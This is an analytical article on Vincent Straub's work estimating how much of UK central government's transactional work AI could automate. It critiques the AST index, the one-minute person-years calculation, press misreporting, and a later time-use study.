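# Vincent Straub on measuring AI's productivity gains in government

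## Who Vincent Straub is and why he wanted government work measured

Vincent Straub is a researcher at the University of Oxford. He previously worked on public policy at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). There he led an attempt to estimate how much AI could help automate the British government's everyday dealings with the public. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (March 2024), Straub, Hashem and colleagues estimated that UK central government and its users carry out about one billion transactions a year. They defined a transaction as one recorded exchange of information, money, permission, goods or services between a user and a government body, such as applying for a visa or checking online whether a car is taxed. Roughly 143 million of these transactions require an official to decide something, and the team judged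 84% of those 143 million to be highly automatable.

Such an estimate describes what work technology could take over. It doesn't show whether a government that uses AI gets more done, or does the same work better or more cheaply.

### From the Turing Institute to health research

Straub worked at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and then as a research assistant at the Oxford Internet Institute. His research at the time covered cybersecurity, computational social science, decision-making and the effects of AI on society, according to *Vince J. Straub*, a short author biography in the *Journal of Information Warfare*. By October 2022 he was at the Turing Institute. One of his early papers there was *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022), a long literature review written with Morgan and colleagues. *Government Information Quarterly* published it the following year.

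When the automation study came out in 2024, Straub already had a second affiliation, with the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford, and he gave his Oxford address for correspondence. He is a doctoral fellow at the centre. According to the centre's staff profile, *Vincent Straub*, his thesis is about Our Future Health, the UK's largest health research programme. He is assessing how representative the programme is and what researchers could learn from it about mental and reproductive health. He is also an artist and has shown work at Tate Modern.

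Straub's profile at the wider department, Oxford Population Health (*Vincent Straub*), still lists AI governance among his interests, but after men's health, social epidemiology and reproductive genetics. The recent publications it lists, from 2025 and 2026, all concern health or genetics. His May 2026 article for general readers, *Declining birth rates are drawing attention to reproductive health and fertility*, also concerns health.

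His published position on AI in government therefore dates from 2022 to 2024. In the literature review, Straub and colleagues gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of the state of the art, so his papers don't cover the systems that officials have now. His method and reasoning are less dated, because neither depends much on which model is current.

### Automation potential and realised gain

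Productivity is output per unit of input. In a government office, the output might be applications decided, and the input might be staff hours or money. Productivity rises if the office decides more applications in the same hours, or the same number in fewer hours, as long as the decisions are no worse.

A hypothetical passport office shows how much two common ways of talking about AI and productivity can differ. The office has 50 officials, who decide 10,000 applications a week, or 200 each. Every application involves ten tasks. Eight are routine, meaning repetitive work that somebody could write down as explicit rules, such as logging the form, checking that the fee has arrived, matching the applicant's name to the one on the old passport, and filing the papers. The other two take judgement, such as deciding whether a damaged birth certificate is genuine or interviewing an applicant whose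 story is inconsistent. Software could in principle do eight of the ten tasks, or 80%. That share is the office's automation potential, and an analyst can calculate it from the list of tasks before the office has bought anything.

Now suppose the office installs a system. A year later the same 50 officials decide 11,000 applications a week, or 220 each, which is 10% more than before. Over the same year, a similar office without the system went from 200 to 212 per official, because the application form moved online and fewer people now fill it in wrongly. If the first office would have reached 212 anyway, the system has added 8 applications per official per week, a little under 4%. This is the realised gain, the measured improvement in output, quality or cost after a system is in use, compared with what would have happened without it. If the officials also let more mistakes through than before,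 the true gain is smaller and could be negative. In each case the automation potential is still eight tenths.

Saved time also may not increase output. If the system saves each official an hour a day but passport applications keep arriving at the same rate, the office decides as many as before. It gains only if it pays for fewer hours of work, or if officials spend the saved hour on other valuable work, such as a backlog of difficult cases.

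In the 2024 study, Straub and his co-authors estimated the technical feasibility of partly automating services. They had no system in use whose effects they could observe.

### The case for measuring single decisions

Officials were enthusiastic about AI before anyone could say how much it would save. In *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, Parker recounts that Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, called AI a "silver bullet" that could bring higher productivity and vast efficiency savings. But in the same week that the Turing Institute publicised its study, the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that AI was not yet widely used across government, although 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning it. Horton (2024) reported both findings in *Most government services could be automated with AI*.

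Straub and his co-authors start their paper from this enthusiasm and accept that the general opportunity is evident. But they argue that nobody knew exactly where in government the technology would fit, and hence where the savings might lie. A service such as a visa or a pension often involves a chain of steps in which officials read documents, confirm identities and judge eligibility. Long chains keep applicants waiting and take up their time as well as officials' time. A minister who wants to shorten them needs to know which services people use most and what officials do in each.

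Straub and his co-authors argue that existing research did not supply this because scholars had worked at the wrong scale. Scholars of bureaucracy, from Max Weber onwards, have long written about the nature of the institution, including how officials influence policy and how politicians delegate to them, but they were not trying to count what passes through it. Political economists measure the size of government in money, either as total budgets or as spending by department. Other researchers have studied particular procedures, for example to see whether simpler rules lead more people to claim a benefit, or whether online self-service makes citizens do the caseworker's job. Those studies typically cover one or two procedures each.

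The passport office's annual budget, for example, would not show that eight of its ten tasks are routine. A careful study of how the office checks fees would not help anyone decide whether to start with passports or visas. To decide that, someone has to measure, in the same way for many services, both how many transactions each one handles and what work a transaction involves.

Straub and his co-authors say nobody had done so because researchers lacked both access to the data and a theoretical reason to want it. Both obstacles were shrinking by 2024. Government had moved enough of its business online to leave detailed records, and AI had given researchers a reason to ask which bureaucratic decisions a machine could make in whole or in part.

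The team's claim that government work had been neglected is truer of what the work involves than of how much of it there is. The government published transaction counts for many services on its Performance Platform website until 2017, and the team relied heavily on them. Their newer step was to combine those counts with a description of the tasks. They borrowed the approach from labour economics, where researchers had been scoring occupations for automation for two decades. To the team's knowledge, nobody had yet applied it to government in detail.

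Straub and his co-authors rate services, while most earlier studies rate occupations, such as clerk or accountant. They treat a service as a bundle of tasks and leave aside who performs them, so they can say that software could do part of the work on a passport application without implying that it could replace the official. Rating services is also more useful to a manager. One administrative officer may work on several services, so the manager couldn't tell from a score for the job where to start.

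A weaker point in the argument is the step from where AI could be applied to where the savings are. Knowing where AI could be applied helps narrow the search, since nobody can run a trial everywhere at once. But a service full of routine tasks may have little left to save if officials already get through them quickly, or if an older computer system does them. The paper refers to "potential savings", and the word "potential" is easily dropped when people repeat the claim. A department can use the map to decide where to look, but someone still has to check whether the savings are there.

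### Who did what in the 2024 study

The paper has eight authors: Straub, Youmna Hashem, Jonathan Bright, Satyam Bhagwanani, Deborah Morgan, John Francis, Saba Esnaashari and Helen Margetts. All of them belonged to the Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme. The paper includes a fairly precise statement of each author's contributions.

Straub collected all the secondary data, which other bodies had already gathered. He designed the study's central score, the Automatability of Service Tasks (AST) index, which runs from 0 for a service with no routine tasks to 1 for a service with only routine tasks. He also did the analysis and made the figures and tables. He and Hashem designed a separate grading scheme for how far generative AI might help with services that score low on the index. Bright and Francis built the statistical model that estimates transaction volumes where no count existed.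 All eight authors helped assign tasks to services by hand. Straub, Hashem and Bright interpreted the results and drafted the text.

Straub is therefore mainly responsible for defending the index, and Bright and Francis for defending the estimated volumes. The whole group assigned tasks to services, which required a good deal of personal judgement. They thank two civil servants, Clifford Sheppard of the Government Digital Service and Matthew Lyon of the Central Digital and Data Office, for comments and additional data.

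Bright, then the institute's head of AI for public services, rather than Straub, spoke for the study in PublicTechnology's *More than four in five government transactions ripe for automation* (2024). Bright made the remark there about how much saving even one minute per transaction would be worth, although the calculation behind it is in the joint paper.

### The complaint about vocabulary

While working on measurement, Straub also argued that people who study AI in government use terms inconsistently. He made this argument most fully in the 2022 literature review, in which he and his colleagues identified and grouped 69 key terms that often occur together in AI research. They found that many of these terms overlap or are used interchangeably, such as "comprehensibility", "intelligibility" and "understandability". They attributed this to researchers in public administration, political science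 and computer science developing concepts in relative isolation. They proposed three broader criteria for judging government AI systems: operational fitness, epistemic alignment and normative divergence.

He returned to the theme in *Unite the study of AI in government*, an opinion column that the journal *AI & Society* accepted within days of the automation study's release. In it, Straub and Bright (2024) describe a "relational problem" in which terms are ambiguous, nobody has settled how they relate to each other, and glossaries conflict. "Fairness", for example, can mean very different things to a social scientist and a machine-learning engineer. Straub and Bright argue that each field therefore produces its own metrics and standards, which weakens the research and makes it less useful to policymakers. They call for a shared glossary and an accepted typology for sorting AI systems by their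 attributes.

Writing alone for Apolitical, a website for public servants, Straub criticised the language politicians and the press use about AI. His main example was "hallucinate", the usual word for when a chatbot makes things up. He objected that the word suggests a mind that sometimes imagines things, and offered "malfunction" as a possible replacement. But "malfunction" has a problem too, because a language model works the same way whether the sentence it produces is true or false. Straub proposed that governments and international organisations champion a common glossary. He noted that the EU had made progress on one and that the UK had no equivalent.

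Neither of the two shorter pieces offers evidence that bad vocabulary has led to a bad decision, and the *AI & Society* column is openly an opinion piece. The press coverage of Straub's own study illustrates the problem better than any example he gives. PublicTechnology's headline refers to more than four in five government transactions, but the 84% applies only to the 143 million that involve a decision. Horton's headline describes most government services as open to automation, although the study's claim was about the tasks inside transactions. The paper's own wording is also confusing, because it calls the 143 million transactions "complex" and then reports that most of the work in them is routine.

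The two lines of work are also in some tension. In the review, Straub and colleagues criticised writers who discuss AI in government through a single concept, and named "automation" and "efficiency" as terms that dominate discussion of its potential. They wrote that such accounts leave out ethical, legal and institutional factors. The AST index is a single number for automation, and it does not measure whether a citizen could contest an automated refusal or whether an official could explain one.

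The Washington think tank CSIS has since taken up the same complaint about newer systems. Its *Lost in Definition* concerns confusion over "agentic AI", the label for systems that plan and act over several steps with little supervision. CSIS wants the US government to classify these systems by where they sit in a workflow, what authority they exercise and who is accountable for them. In June 2026, when *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* appeared, researchers were still working on the typology that Straub and Bright had asked for.

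## Counting transactions and scoring how automatable they are

Before scoring any services, the team had to find out which ones existed and how much people used them. The government kept no official public list, so Straub and colleagues started from one that civil servants working on digital services maintain as a community project, and collected each service's page from the government website, gov.uk. This gave them 377 active services in 57 central government organisations. The Department for Education and HM Revenue and Customs (the tax authority) had the most, with 30 each.

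Volumes were harder to find. In July 2012 the Government Digital Service (2013), the unit in charge of putting public services online, had published the government's first full list of transactional services with their yearly volumes. The team used the unit's last published figure for each service, from 2017, where there was one. Otherwise they used the latest figure in an older dataset that the unit's staff had shared, and if that had none, they searched the web. Some figures covered a single quarter, so the team multiplied them by four, which gives the wrong yearly total for any service with a busy season. One team member matched the figures to services and two others checked the matches.

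Only 118 of the 377 services had a recorded volume. Many of the others were only a few years old, because Covid-19 and Britain's departure from the EU had created new services and Universal Credit had replaced older benefits. The team concluded from this turnover that government should automate general procedures, since a tool built for one service may outlast it.

For the remaining 259 services, Bright and Francis's model estimated volume from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. The model has an R-squared of 0.81, meaning that it accounts for 81% of the variation in volume among the services it was fitted to. That is a good fit, but the services with known volumes include most of the largest ones, while the other 259 are typically smaller or newer. The team describes the results as rough estimates. It also suggests that government could use web visits in place of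 detailed counts, though someone would still need to collect new counts occasionally to check that the relationship holds.

The total came to 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of them are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, a number raised by insurers and by roadside cameras that look up number plates automatically. The median service handles about 44,000 transactions a year. Straub and colleagues point out that their total is close to the 1.03 billion that the government's own platform showed in 2017. This is weak evidence that the total is right, because many of their figures came from that platform.

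The count covers only transactions that start a service, so it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the dealings with almost 1.4 million existing claimants. It also excludes local councils, the police and the health service. The team is confident that a full count would reach tens of billions, but acknowledges that it cannot show this.

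### How much of the count is modelled

Straub and colleagues argue that the model's errors "do not affect the overall results too much", because only 99 million of the 965 million transactions come from the model. The other transactions, about 866 million, come from services with a recorded volume.

An error of 30 million in the modelled volumes would change the total by only about 3%. But the study's main claim concerns the 143 million transactions in decision-based services, where officials must decide something, and these exclude the vehicle tax checks that dominate the recorded volumes. If the whole error fell on decision-based services, it would equal 21% of their volume.

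The paper does not divide the 143 million transactions into recorded and modelled ones. Based on the published totals, the modelled part could be as large as 99 million, or 69%, but it could be small if the biggest decision-based services all had recorded volumes. The team classed 201 services as decision-based, which leaves 176 others. Even if all 176 were among the 259 services without a recorded volume, at least 83 decision-based services would still depend on the model.

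The team released its data with a source for each volume, so anyone can settle the question by adding up the modelled volumes of the 201 services. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the 143 million as less certain than the 965 million. The recorded volumes have errors too, since most date from 2017 or earlier and the study applies them to services running in 2023.

### The theory of routine tasks

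The scores are based on an economic theory of which work computers can take over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, whether mental or manual, but help workers with problem-solving and complex communication. Their argument reflected how people wrote software at the time. A programmer could tell a computer to reject any form without a signature, but nobody could write down all the ways an experienced official notices that something is wrong with an applicant's story.

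Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019), in a discussion paper for the Tinbergen Institute, a Dutch centre for economic research, turned the theory into a score for occupations. They sorted 3,264 tasks from the International Standard Classification of Occupations into five categories:

- routine cognitive, such as checking records for accuracy
- routine manual, such as sorting mail
- non-routine analytic, such as evaluating a policy
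- non-routine interactive, such as negotiating or interviewing
- non-routine manual, such as cleaning or driving

Under their classification, all of a bookkeeping clerk's tasks are routine and none of a window cleaner's are, so "routine" here does not mean easy or badly paid.

### Calculating the AST index

Straub's index applies the same arithmetic to a service. Call the number of routine tasks in the service R and the number of non-routine tasks N. The score is then

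(R − N) / (R + N)

which runs from −1, when no task is routine, to 1, when every task is. To make the score easier to interpret, the team rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which means adding 1 and dividing by 2.

The AST index is the share of a service's tasks that are routine, because the rescaling step always cancels the subtraction in the first step and leaves R / (R + N). For an invented service with eight tasks, six of them routine, the first step gives (6 − 2) / 8, or 0.5. Rescaling gives (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, which is the same as six out of eight. Straub and colleagues confirm this when they describe a score of 0.75 as equivalent to a routine share of 0.75.

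Mihaylov and Tijdens put about 13% of their tasks in two categories, such as a task that combines preparing tax returns with contesting disputed claims, and they count each of these tasks twice in the denominator. Straub's team describes dividing by the number of tasks. Anyone repeating the calculation has to choose one method, because a service with mixed tasks could get a slightly different score under each.

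### Choosing the tasks for each service

Deciding which tasks a service contains is much harder than the arithmetic. The team left 176 services unscored because they only gave information, offered too little data to classify, or required a government account to open. For each of the other 201, at least one author looked at the public web page, read the guidance and followed the steps of an application as far as possible. The author then inferred what officials would have to do to process it, and picked matching tasks from a list of 193 in the international classification.

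This list is much shorter than the list of 3,264 tasks that Mihaylov and Tijdens took from the same classification, and the paper does not explain how the two relate. Mihaylov and Tijdens found that routine cognitive tasks make up over 70% of clerical work, so a list drawn mainly from clerical occupations would raise scores regardless of the service being scored.

Services had 7.1 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The paper gives the maximum as 230, which must be a misprint, because one service with 230 tasks would push the standard deviation above 15. The authors assigned each of these four tasks to more than 100 services: recording and filing information, verifying that information is accurate, storing completed documents on a computer, and maintaining a computer filing system.

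Three of these four tasks are kinds of filing, so the score depends on how finely the list divides filing. A service with all four tasks plus one judgement about eligibility scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8. If the list had a single entry for filing, the same service would score 2 out of 3, or 0.67, even though the officials' work would be identical. The index also gives every task equal weight, however long it takes.

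Each service has so few tasks that one author's judgement can change its score considerably. A service with six routine tasks out of seven scores 0.86, and reclassifying one of the six as non-routine lowers the score to 0.71. The paper reports no test of whether two authors would have given the same service the same tasks, although the team had two people check the matching of volumes.

Relying on public web pages may also bias the coding towards routine work. An applicant for a licence sees a form, a fee and a request for documents, but much less of what officials do when a document looks forged. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that they worked largely from their desks, without the organisations that provide the services, and that they cannot be sure the tasks are right. They also note that the international classification they used is not adapted to British public services. They recommend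 that government repeat the exercise in more detail with the officials who do the work.

### What the scores show

Of the 201 services, 149 (74%) score 0.75 or more, the level at which the team calls a service highly automatable. Sixty-six score exactly 1, and only one scores below 0.5. The 149 services handle about 120 million of the 143 million transactions (84%), so they are busier on average than the other 52.

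Every service of the two driving agencies, which handle licences, vehicle records and tests, passes the threshold. Renewing a licence, for example, mostly means checking details against a record and updating it. By contrast, appealing against a visa or immigration decision is among the least automatable services, as one would expect, since somebody has to weigh the applicant's arguments against the original decision. National security vetting and the King's Awards for Enterprise, a prize for businesses, also fall below the threshold. By topic, benefits and childcare score low on the index, while education and training score high.

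This ranking is plausible, and the result for transactions is more robust than the coding problems might suggest. Seventy services score between 0.9 and 1, and they handle roughly 90 million transactions. (The paper gives this as 69% of the volume, although 90 million is 63% of 143 million.) The other 79 services above the threshold are the most likely to fall below it if somebody reclassifies a task. Even if all 79 did, well over half of complex transactions would still be in services rated highly automatable.

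A third of the services in which an official must by definition decide something got a perfect score, meaning they were coded as having no task that calls for judgement. This may be correct, because an official can decide by applying a rule, for instance when a licence depends only on age, fee and identity. But the coding could also give this result if web pages leave out the difficult part of the work.

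### Where the threshold comes from

Straub and colleagues took the 0.75 threshold from "previous literature" rather than deriving it from government work. Mihaylov and Tijdens, whose method they largely follow, used 70%, which they took from studies such as a well-known forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. In that forecast, 70% was a cut-off for the probability that computers could take over an occupation. Mihaylov and Tijdens used it as a cut-off for a share of tasks, and Straub's team then applied a slightly stricter version to services. None of these steps established that anything changes when three-quarters of the tasks are routine.

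Mihaylov and Tijdens called their count of automatable occupations a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They found that 6% of occupations consisted entirely of routine tasks yet still existed, and concluded that a high routine share does not guarantee automation. With a 70% cut-off, they counted 16% of occupations as highly automatable, while Straub's team used a stricter cut-off and counted 74% of government services. Part of the gap is surely real, because these services consist largely of paperwork and the occupations include bricklayers and surgeons. Some of it may come from the shorter task list and the coding from web pages.

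### What counts as routine

Researchers define "routine" differently, so a score with two decimal places suggests more precision than the term supports. Autor and colleagues call a task routine if it follows explicit rules. Mihaylov and Tijdens instead asked whether any technology of the day could replace a person doing it. They therefore classed translating written texts and approving or rejecting loan applications as routine, and driving as non-routine, but expected driving to change category once cars could drive themselves. If "routine" already means that a machine can do the task, then calling a service automatable because its tasks are routine is nearly circular.

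Other researchers define "routine" by repetition and exactness, which gives different results. In an American survey of occupations, 99% of dental hygienists said that repeating the same activities was very or extremely important in their job, yet Mihaylov and Tijdens considered the job impossible to program. Their scores for routine cognitive tasks had correlations of 0.41 and 0.57 with those from two earlier studies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the two earlier studies was even lower, at 0.36. For analytic tasks, Mihaylov and Tijdens's scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with both studies. Government office work is largely routine cognitive work, so the index relies mainly on the category that researchers measure least consistently.

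Mihaylov and Tijdens admit that their classification reflects their subjective judgement, and Straub's team acknowledges that researchers often debate the label. A reader can reasonably trust the index to distinguish a licence renewal from a visa appeal, but not a service scoring 0.74 from one scoring 0.78.

### A separate scale for generative AI

The theory of routine tasks describes software that follows written rules. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, learns from examples, so it can attempt tasks for which nobody has written the rules. Straub and Hashem's separate scale for low-scoring services allows for this by grading each service's potential for generative AI as none, low, medium or high. The grade reflects the service's tasks, how officials organise the work and what tools they use.

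The team applied the scale to 20 busy services with AST scores below 0.75. It graded only one as high, the service for registering a rental property as exempt from minimum energy efficiency standards. Fourteen were medium, including legal aid, pension credit, and the student and skilled worker visas. The other five were low, including national security vetting and, more surprisingly, the standard visitor visa.

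Straub and colleagues conclude that generative AI raises the potential for automation above what the share of routine tasks would suggest. Their scale does not fully support this, because by their own definition it does not distinguish automating a task from helping an official do it. A medium grade for legal aid could mean that a model drafts letters while a caseworker makes every decision. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds that many methods for predicting automation likewise do not separate partial from full automation. The 20 services are also a minority of the 52 below the threshold.

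Even so, the second scale already cast doubt on the theory behind the first. The AST index is based on the assumption that machines can't take over a service's non-routine tasks, while the second scale exists because they might be able to. If they can, a low AST score no longer shows that a service has little automation potential, only that older kinds of software would be poor at automating it.

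Models have since gone much further beyond routine work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that models can complete increasingly long tasks, including some that would take a skilled person hours. This shows that a machine can do tasks that are not routine. But the tasks mostly involve software, so the result does not establish that a model could decide a visa appeal well.

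## Turning the score into hours saved, and what the figure cannot show

A share of automatable transactions does not tell a minister how much work the government might save. To estimate that, Straub and colleagues assumed a saving of one minute on every transaction in a highly automatable service. The calculation has four steps:

1. 84% of 143 million transactions is about 120 million.
2. One minute for each is 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours.
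3. A full-time employee in the UK works 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks a year, allowing for holidays, which makes 1,693 hours.
4. Dividing 2 million hours by 1,693 gives about 1,180 years of one person's work, which the paper rounds to 1,200 person-years.

The paper's abstract refers to a minute saved "per complex transaction", which would mean counting all 143 million and would give about 1,400 person-years. But the main text applies the minute only to the 120 million.

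### The assumed minute

Nobody timed officials to find out whether AI saves them a minute. Straub and his co-authors write of saving "even one minute", which makes the assumption sound cautious, but they offer no evidence for it. The result rises and falls in exact proportion to the assumed saving:

| Assumed saving per transaction | Hours per year | Person-years | Share of 500,000 civil servants |
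|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 330,000 | 200 | 0.04% |
| 1 minute | 2 million | 1,200 | 0.24% |
| 10 minutes | 20 million | 11,800 | 2.4% |

The last column uses the paper's approximate figure for the size of the civil service. The abstract calls the opportunity "huge", but saving a minute per transaction equals the working time of about a quarter of one per cent of the workforce. A month before the study came out, Oliver Dowden called AI the "only sustainable path" to a smaller civil service, according to PublicTechnology, though the one-minute calculation gives that hope little support.

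The paper's staffing figures allow a rough check on which row is plausible, though they are poor, dating from 2021 and missing records for some key organisations. About 75,500 administrative officers and assistants work in the organisations that run highly automatable services. They work about 128 million hours a year, so if they only processed the 120 million transactions, they would have 64 minutes for each. They do plenty of other work, so the true average is probably much lower. A saving of one minute is therefore believable, but ten minutes might be most of the time officials now spend on a typical transaction.

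### What the calculation leaves out

Straub and his co-authors say that they have no measure of how much of the work is already automated. The hours saved depend heavily on this. If a driver renews a licence online and a computer updates the record, no official spends any time that AI could save. If half of the 120 million transactions already work like this, officials would have to save two minutes on each of the others, instead of one, to reach the same total.

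The authors also had no clear time-use data (diary records of how long workers spend on each activity), so they assumed that every task takes equally long. In the hypothetical passport office, eight of the ten tasks are routine, which gives it a score of 0.8 on the AST index. If each routine task takes one minute and each of the two judgements takes 16, routine work fills only 8 minutes out of 40, or 20% of the time. If the routine tasks take five minutes each and the judgements two, the share is 91%. The authors accept that their assumption could overstate or understate the share. This error affects the hours figure through the 84%, because a service can have enough routine tasks to pass the threshold even if they take too little of its time to qualify.

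The authors also state limits that make the total too low. Their transaction count leaves out existing benefit claims, local councils, the police and the health service. Scaling up the 1,200 can't correct for this, because the missing work may contain a different mix of tasks.

The calculation also leaves out the work of checking what the AI produces and correcting its errors, and the cost of buying and running it. The authors do not list these omissions among their limitations. Suppose an official spends five minutes entering the details of an application. Software now enters them, and the official spends four minutes comparing the result with the form, which saves the study's one minute. But if one application in twenty now contains a mistake that the old process would have avoided, and each mistake takes 20 minutes to fix, corrections take an average of one minute per application, which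 cancels the saving and leaves the office still paying for the software.

Generative AI may lower the quality of work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which it reduced the quality of a data analysis task by 12% and made no significant difference to its speed. A fair test also needs the error rate of the old process, which departments often do not know. In Futurescot's *Public acceptance paves way for the digital revolution*, Bright said that government would need to measure how often AI decides correctly and compare that with what happened before.

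Suppose a year of an official's work costs the government £40,000 (an invented figure). A minute is then worth about 39p, and the study's 1,200 person-years are worth about £47 million a year. Software that costs more than 39p per transaction would lose money even if it saved the full minute. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) reported that there was still no agreed view of what it would cost to deliver AI improvements across the public sector, or whether it was feasible.

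Extra demands can also use up the time saved. Bright told Futurescot that this was one of his biggest fears: once an official can write a 1,000-word report quickly, a manager may ask for 5,000 words. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. Among those who had used generative AI, 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. South African users account for much of that figure, and in the UK the share was below 20%. Bright's worry is reasonable, but the British evidence for it is weak. The respondents came from an online panel that does not represent the public sector workforce, and higher expectations are only a loss if the extra work is not worth having.

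### Why the authors would automate procedures, not services

The team advises government to automate general procedures because individual services change quickly. Their records for 2012 to 2023 include 457 services that the government had since retired or replaced and 377 that were still active. Officials in a new service still have to record information and check that it is accurate, so a tool for those tasks would stay useful.

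Cost is another reason for the same advice, though the authors do not give it. At 39p a minute, saving a minute on each of the median service's 44,000 yearly transactions would be worth about £17,000 a year, which would not pay for much custom software. A tool that many services share could spread its cost over millions of transactions.

Tasks that share a general procedure can still differ. Verifying a visa application and verifying a landlord's exemption certificate involve different records and different law, so somebody would have to adapt the tool to each. Old computer systems make this harder. When the ONS, the UK's national statistics office, studied how public sector workers spend their time, some complained of entering the same information repeatedly because their systems did not connect.

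Straub and his co-authors also say that AI could not directly replace the staff who run these services. They believe that few occupations "can or should be entirely replaced by technology", least of all in public services, and that the benefit would be more time for work that needs judgement and discretion. Their figures support this view, since the 75,500 administrative staff would each gain only about seven minutes a day if they shared the 2 million hours equally. That is too little to make any single post unnecessary, so a saving of 1,200 person-years does not mean that 1,200 jobs could be cut.

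### How the claim changed in public

Press reports said that AI could "easily" automate the transactions the paper called "highly automatable". Horton and UKAuthority, a news site for public sector technology, reported this in almost identical sentences, which suggests that they used the same press release. Computer Weekly's article *Turing Institute* also used "easily". But a routine task can be hard to automate, for instance if it depends on paper records. All three articles also quoted Bright's warning that responsible and accurate automation would "require a lot of work".

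News coverage also changed the meaning of the 84% figure. PublicTechnology applied it to services instead of transactions, although only 74% of services pass the threshold. The Indian broadcaster NDTV went further, claiming in the headline of *From Passport Processing To Registering To Vote* (2024) that AI could take over 84% of government jobs. The study did not estimate jobs. Some of the coverage was more careful below the headline. Computer Weekly printed the authors' statement that AI could not directly replace staff, and PublicTechnology listed most of the study's limits, including the equal-time assumption.

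The number of hours shrank in the press, which is unusual. Bright was quoted as saying that saving one minute per transaction would be worth "hundreds of thousands of hours" a year, but the paper's figure is 2 million. Hundreds of thousands of hours would match a saving of ten seconds per transaction. Bright did keep the condition, saying "even if AI could save one minute". PublicTechnology dropped that condition in the summary beneath its headline and said that automation could save hundreds of thousands of hours, which made an assumption read like a finding.

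### The 2025 study with time-use data

A year later, the Turing Institute published an estimate that did use time-use data. *Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 41% of public sector time in Great Britain goes on activities that generative AI could support. Straub was not an author, but four of its seven authors had worked with him on the 2024 paper.

The time-use data came from an ONS pilot survey in February 2024. Public sector workers chose two working days and recorded their main activity in ten-minute slots, producing 3,005 usable diaries from 1,915 people. The Turing team then scored each activity for how much generative AI might reduce the time spent on it. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the team considered what the activity involved, what methods and tools workers used, and what the technology could do. They adapted their scoring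 guide from Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 study of how language models might affect American occupations. Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, says the team scored 91 activities from 0 to 1.

The last step was to combine the scores with the average time that workers spent on each activity, as AOC, a Catalan public body for digital government, explains in its summary. In an invented example, an official spends one hour on email, which scores 0.7, and three hours interviewing applicants, which scores 0.1. The average is 0.4 if both activities count equally, but 0.25 if each counts in proportion to its time, because the official spends most of the time on work that AI can do little to help with.

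The diaries therefore correct the equal-time assumption. They also cover teachers, nurses and police officers, whom the 2024 study left out, and include work on existing cases. In *Mapping the Potential*, the share of time that AI could support ranges from 33% in healthcare to 49% in education. It is 38% for frontline workers and 46% for everyone else.

The 2025 study has wider coverage, but it describes activities such as email and record-keeping, so a minister cannot use it to decide whether to start with visas or pensions. The 2024 study was meant to inform that choice. Researchers also cannot simply convert the diaries into person-years. The ONS did not adjust the sample for people's working patterns, so it warns against adding up its daily averages into weekly or annual totals.

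The 41% figure measures automation potential. The diaries record how long workers spent on their tasks in February 2024, but the scores for what AI could do are the researchers' judgements, and nobody in the study did the same work with and without a tool. AI may also support an activity without eliminating it. If it supported 41% of working time and cut the time that work took by a quarter, it would save about 10% of the total, before counting any time spent checking its output. Some of the tasks may be worth keeping. One participant in the ONS research said that writing reports on individual students informed their teaching, a benefit that might be lost if software wrote the reports. Werner notes that the study did not assess financial costs.

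Scores of this kind are also an imperfect guide to whether people will use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares them with a nationally representative survey of workers and finds that they explain some of the variation in use between tasks, but far from all of it. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) examine how others have used the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and find that people who use them do not always repeat the limits their creators stated.

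On the day the report came out, the UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, also described the 41% as a share of tasks. It said AI could support "up to 41% of tasks", "offering significant time savings". The team had used the diaries to measure time instead of counting tasks.

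## Checking whether AI has really raised productivity

Before estimating how much government work AI could automate, Straub and his co-authors proposed three criteria for judging the AI systems that governments use: operational fitness, epistemic alignment and normative divergence. The criteria cover several things that anyone making a claim about productivity has to get right, although Straub and his co-authors did not write them as a measure of productivity.

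In the 2022 literature review, Straub and colleagues define a system as operationally fit if it meets the standards for how government builds and runs such systems, and if people can expect it to outperform "other agents" at a particular task. The other agent might be an official or an older computer program. So to show that a letter-drafting tool is fit, a department needs to know not only how good the tool's letters are, but also how good the officials' own letters were and how long officials took to write them.

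Epistemic alignment concerns what a system's developers, the officials who run it, the citizens it affects and others know about it. Taken literally, the definition is impossible to satisfy, because it requires all of them to know how the system behaves in every circumstance. The accompanying rating scale is more practical, and a system gets the top grade if each group knows what it needs to. The criterion is meant to show whether claims about operational fitness are warranted. A department that announces a time saving would therefore have to publish how it calculated the number, in enough detail for an outsider to check it.

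Normative divergence is how far a system's behaviour, including its consequences, departs from formal rules and from what the people affected find acceptable. A tool that speeds up benefit decisions by wrongly refusing more claimants would raise the number of decisions per official but fail on this criterion. Straub and colleagues think it is the hardest of the three to standardise, because views of what is acceptable vary by place and change over time.

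The three criteria have two gaps as a test of productivity. Operational fitness covers what a system "can be expected" to do, judging from its design, so it doesn't show whether a gain has actually happened. None of the criteria covers what a system costs or what officials do with the time it saves.

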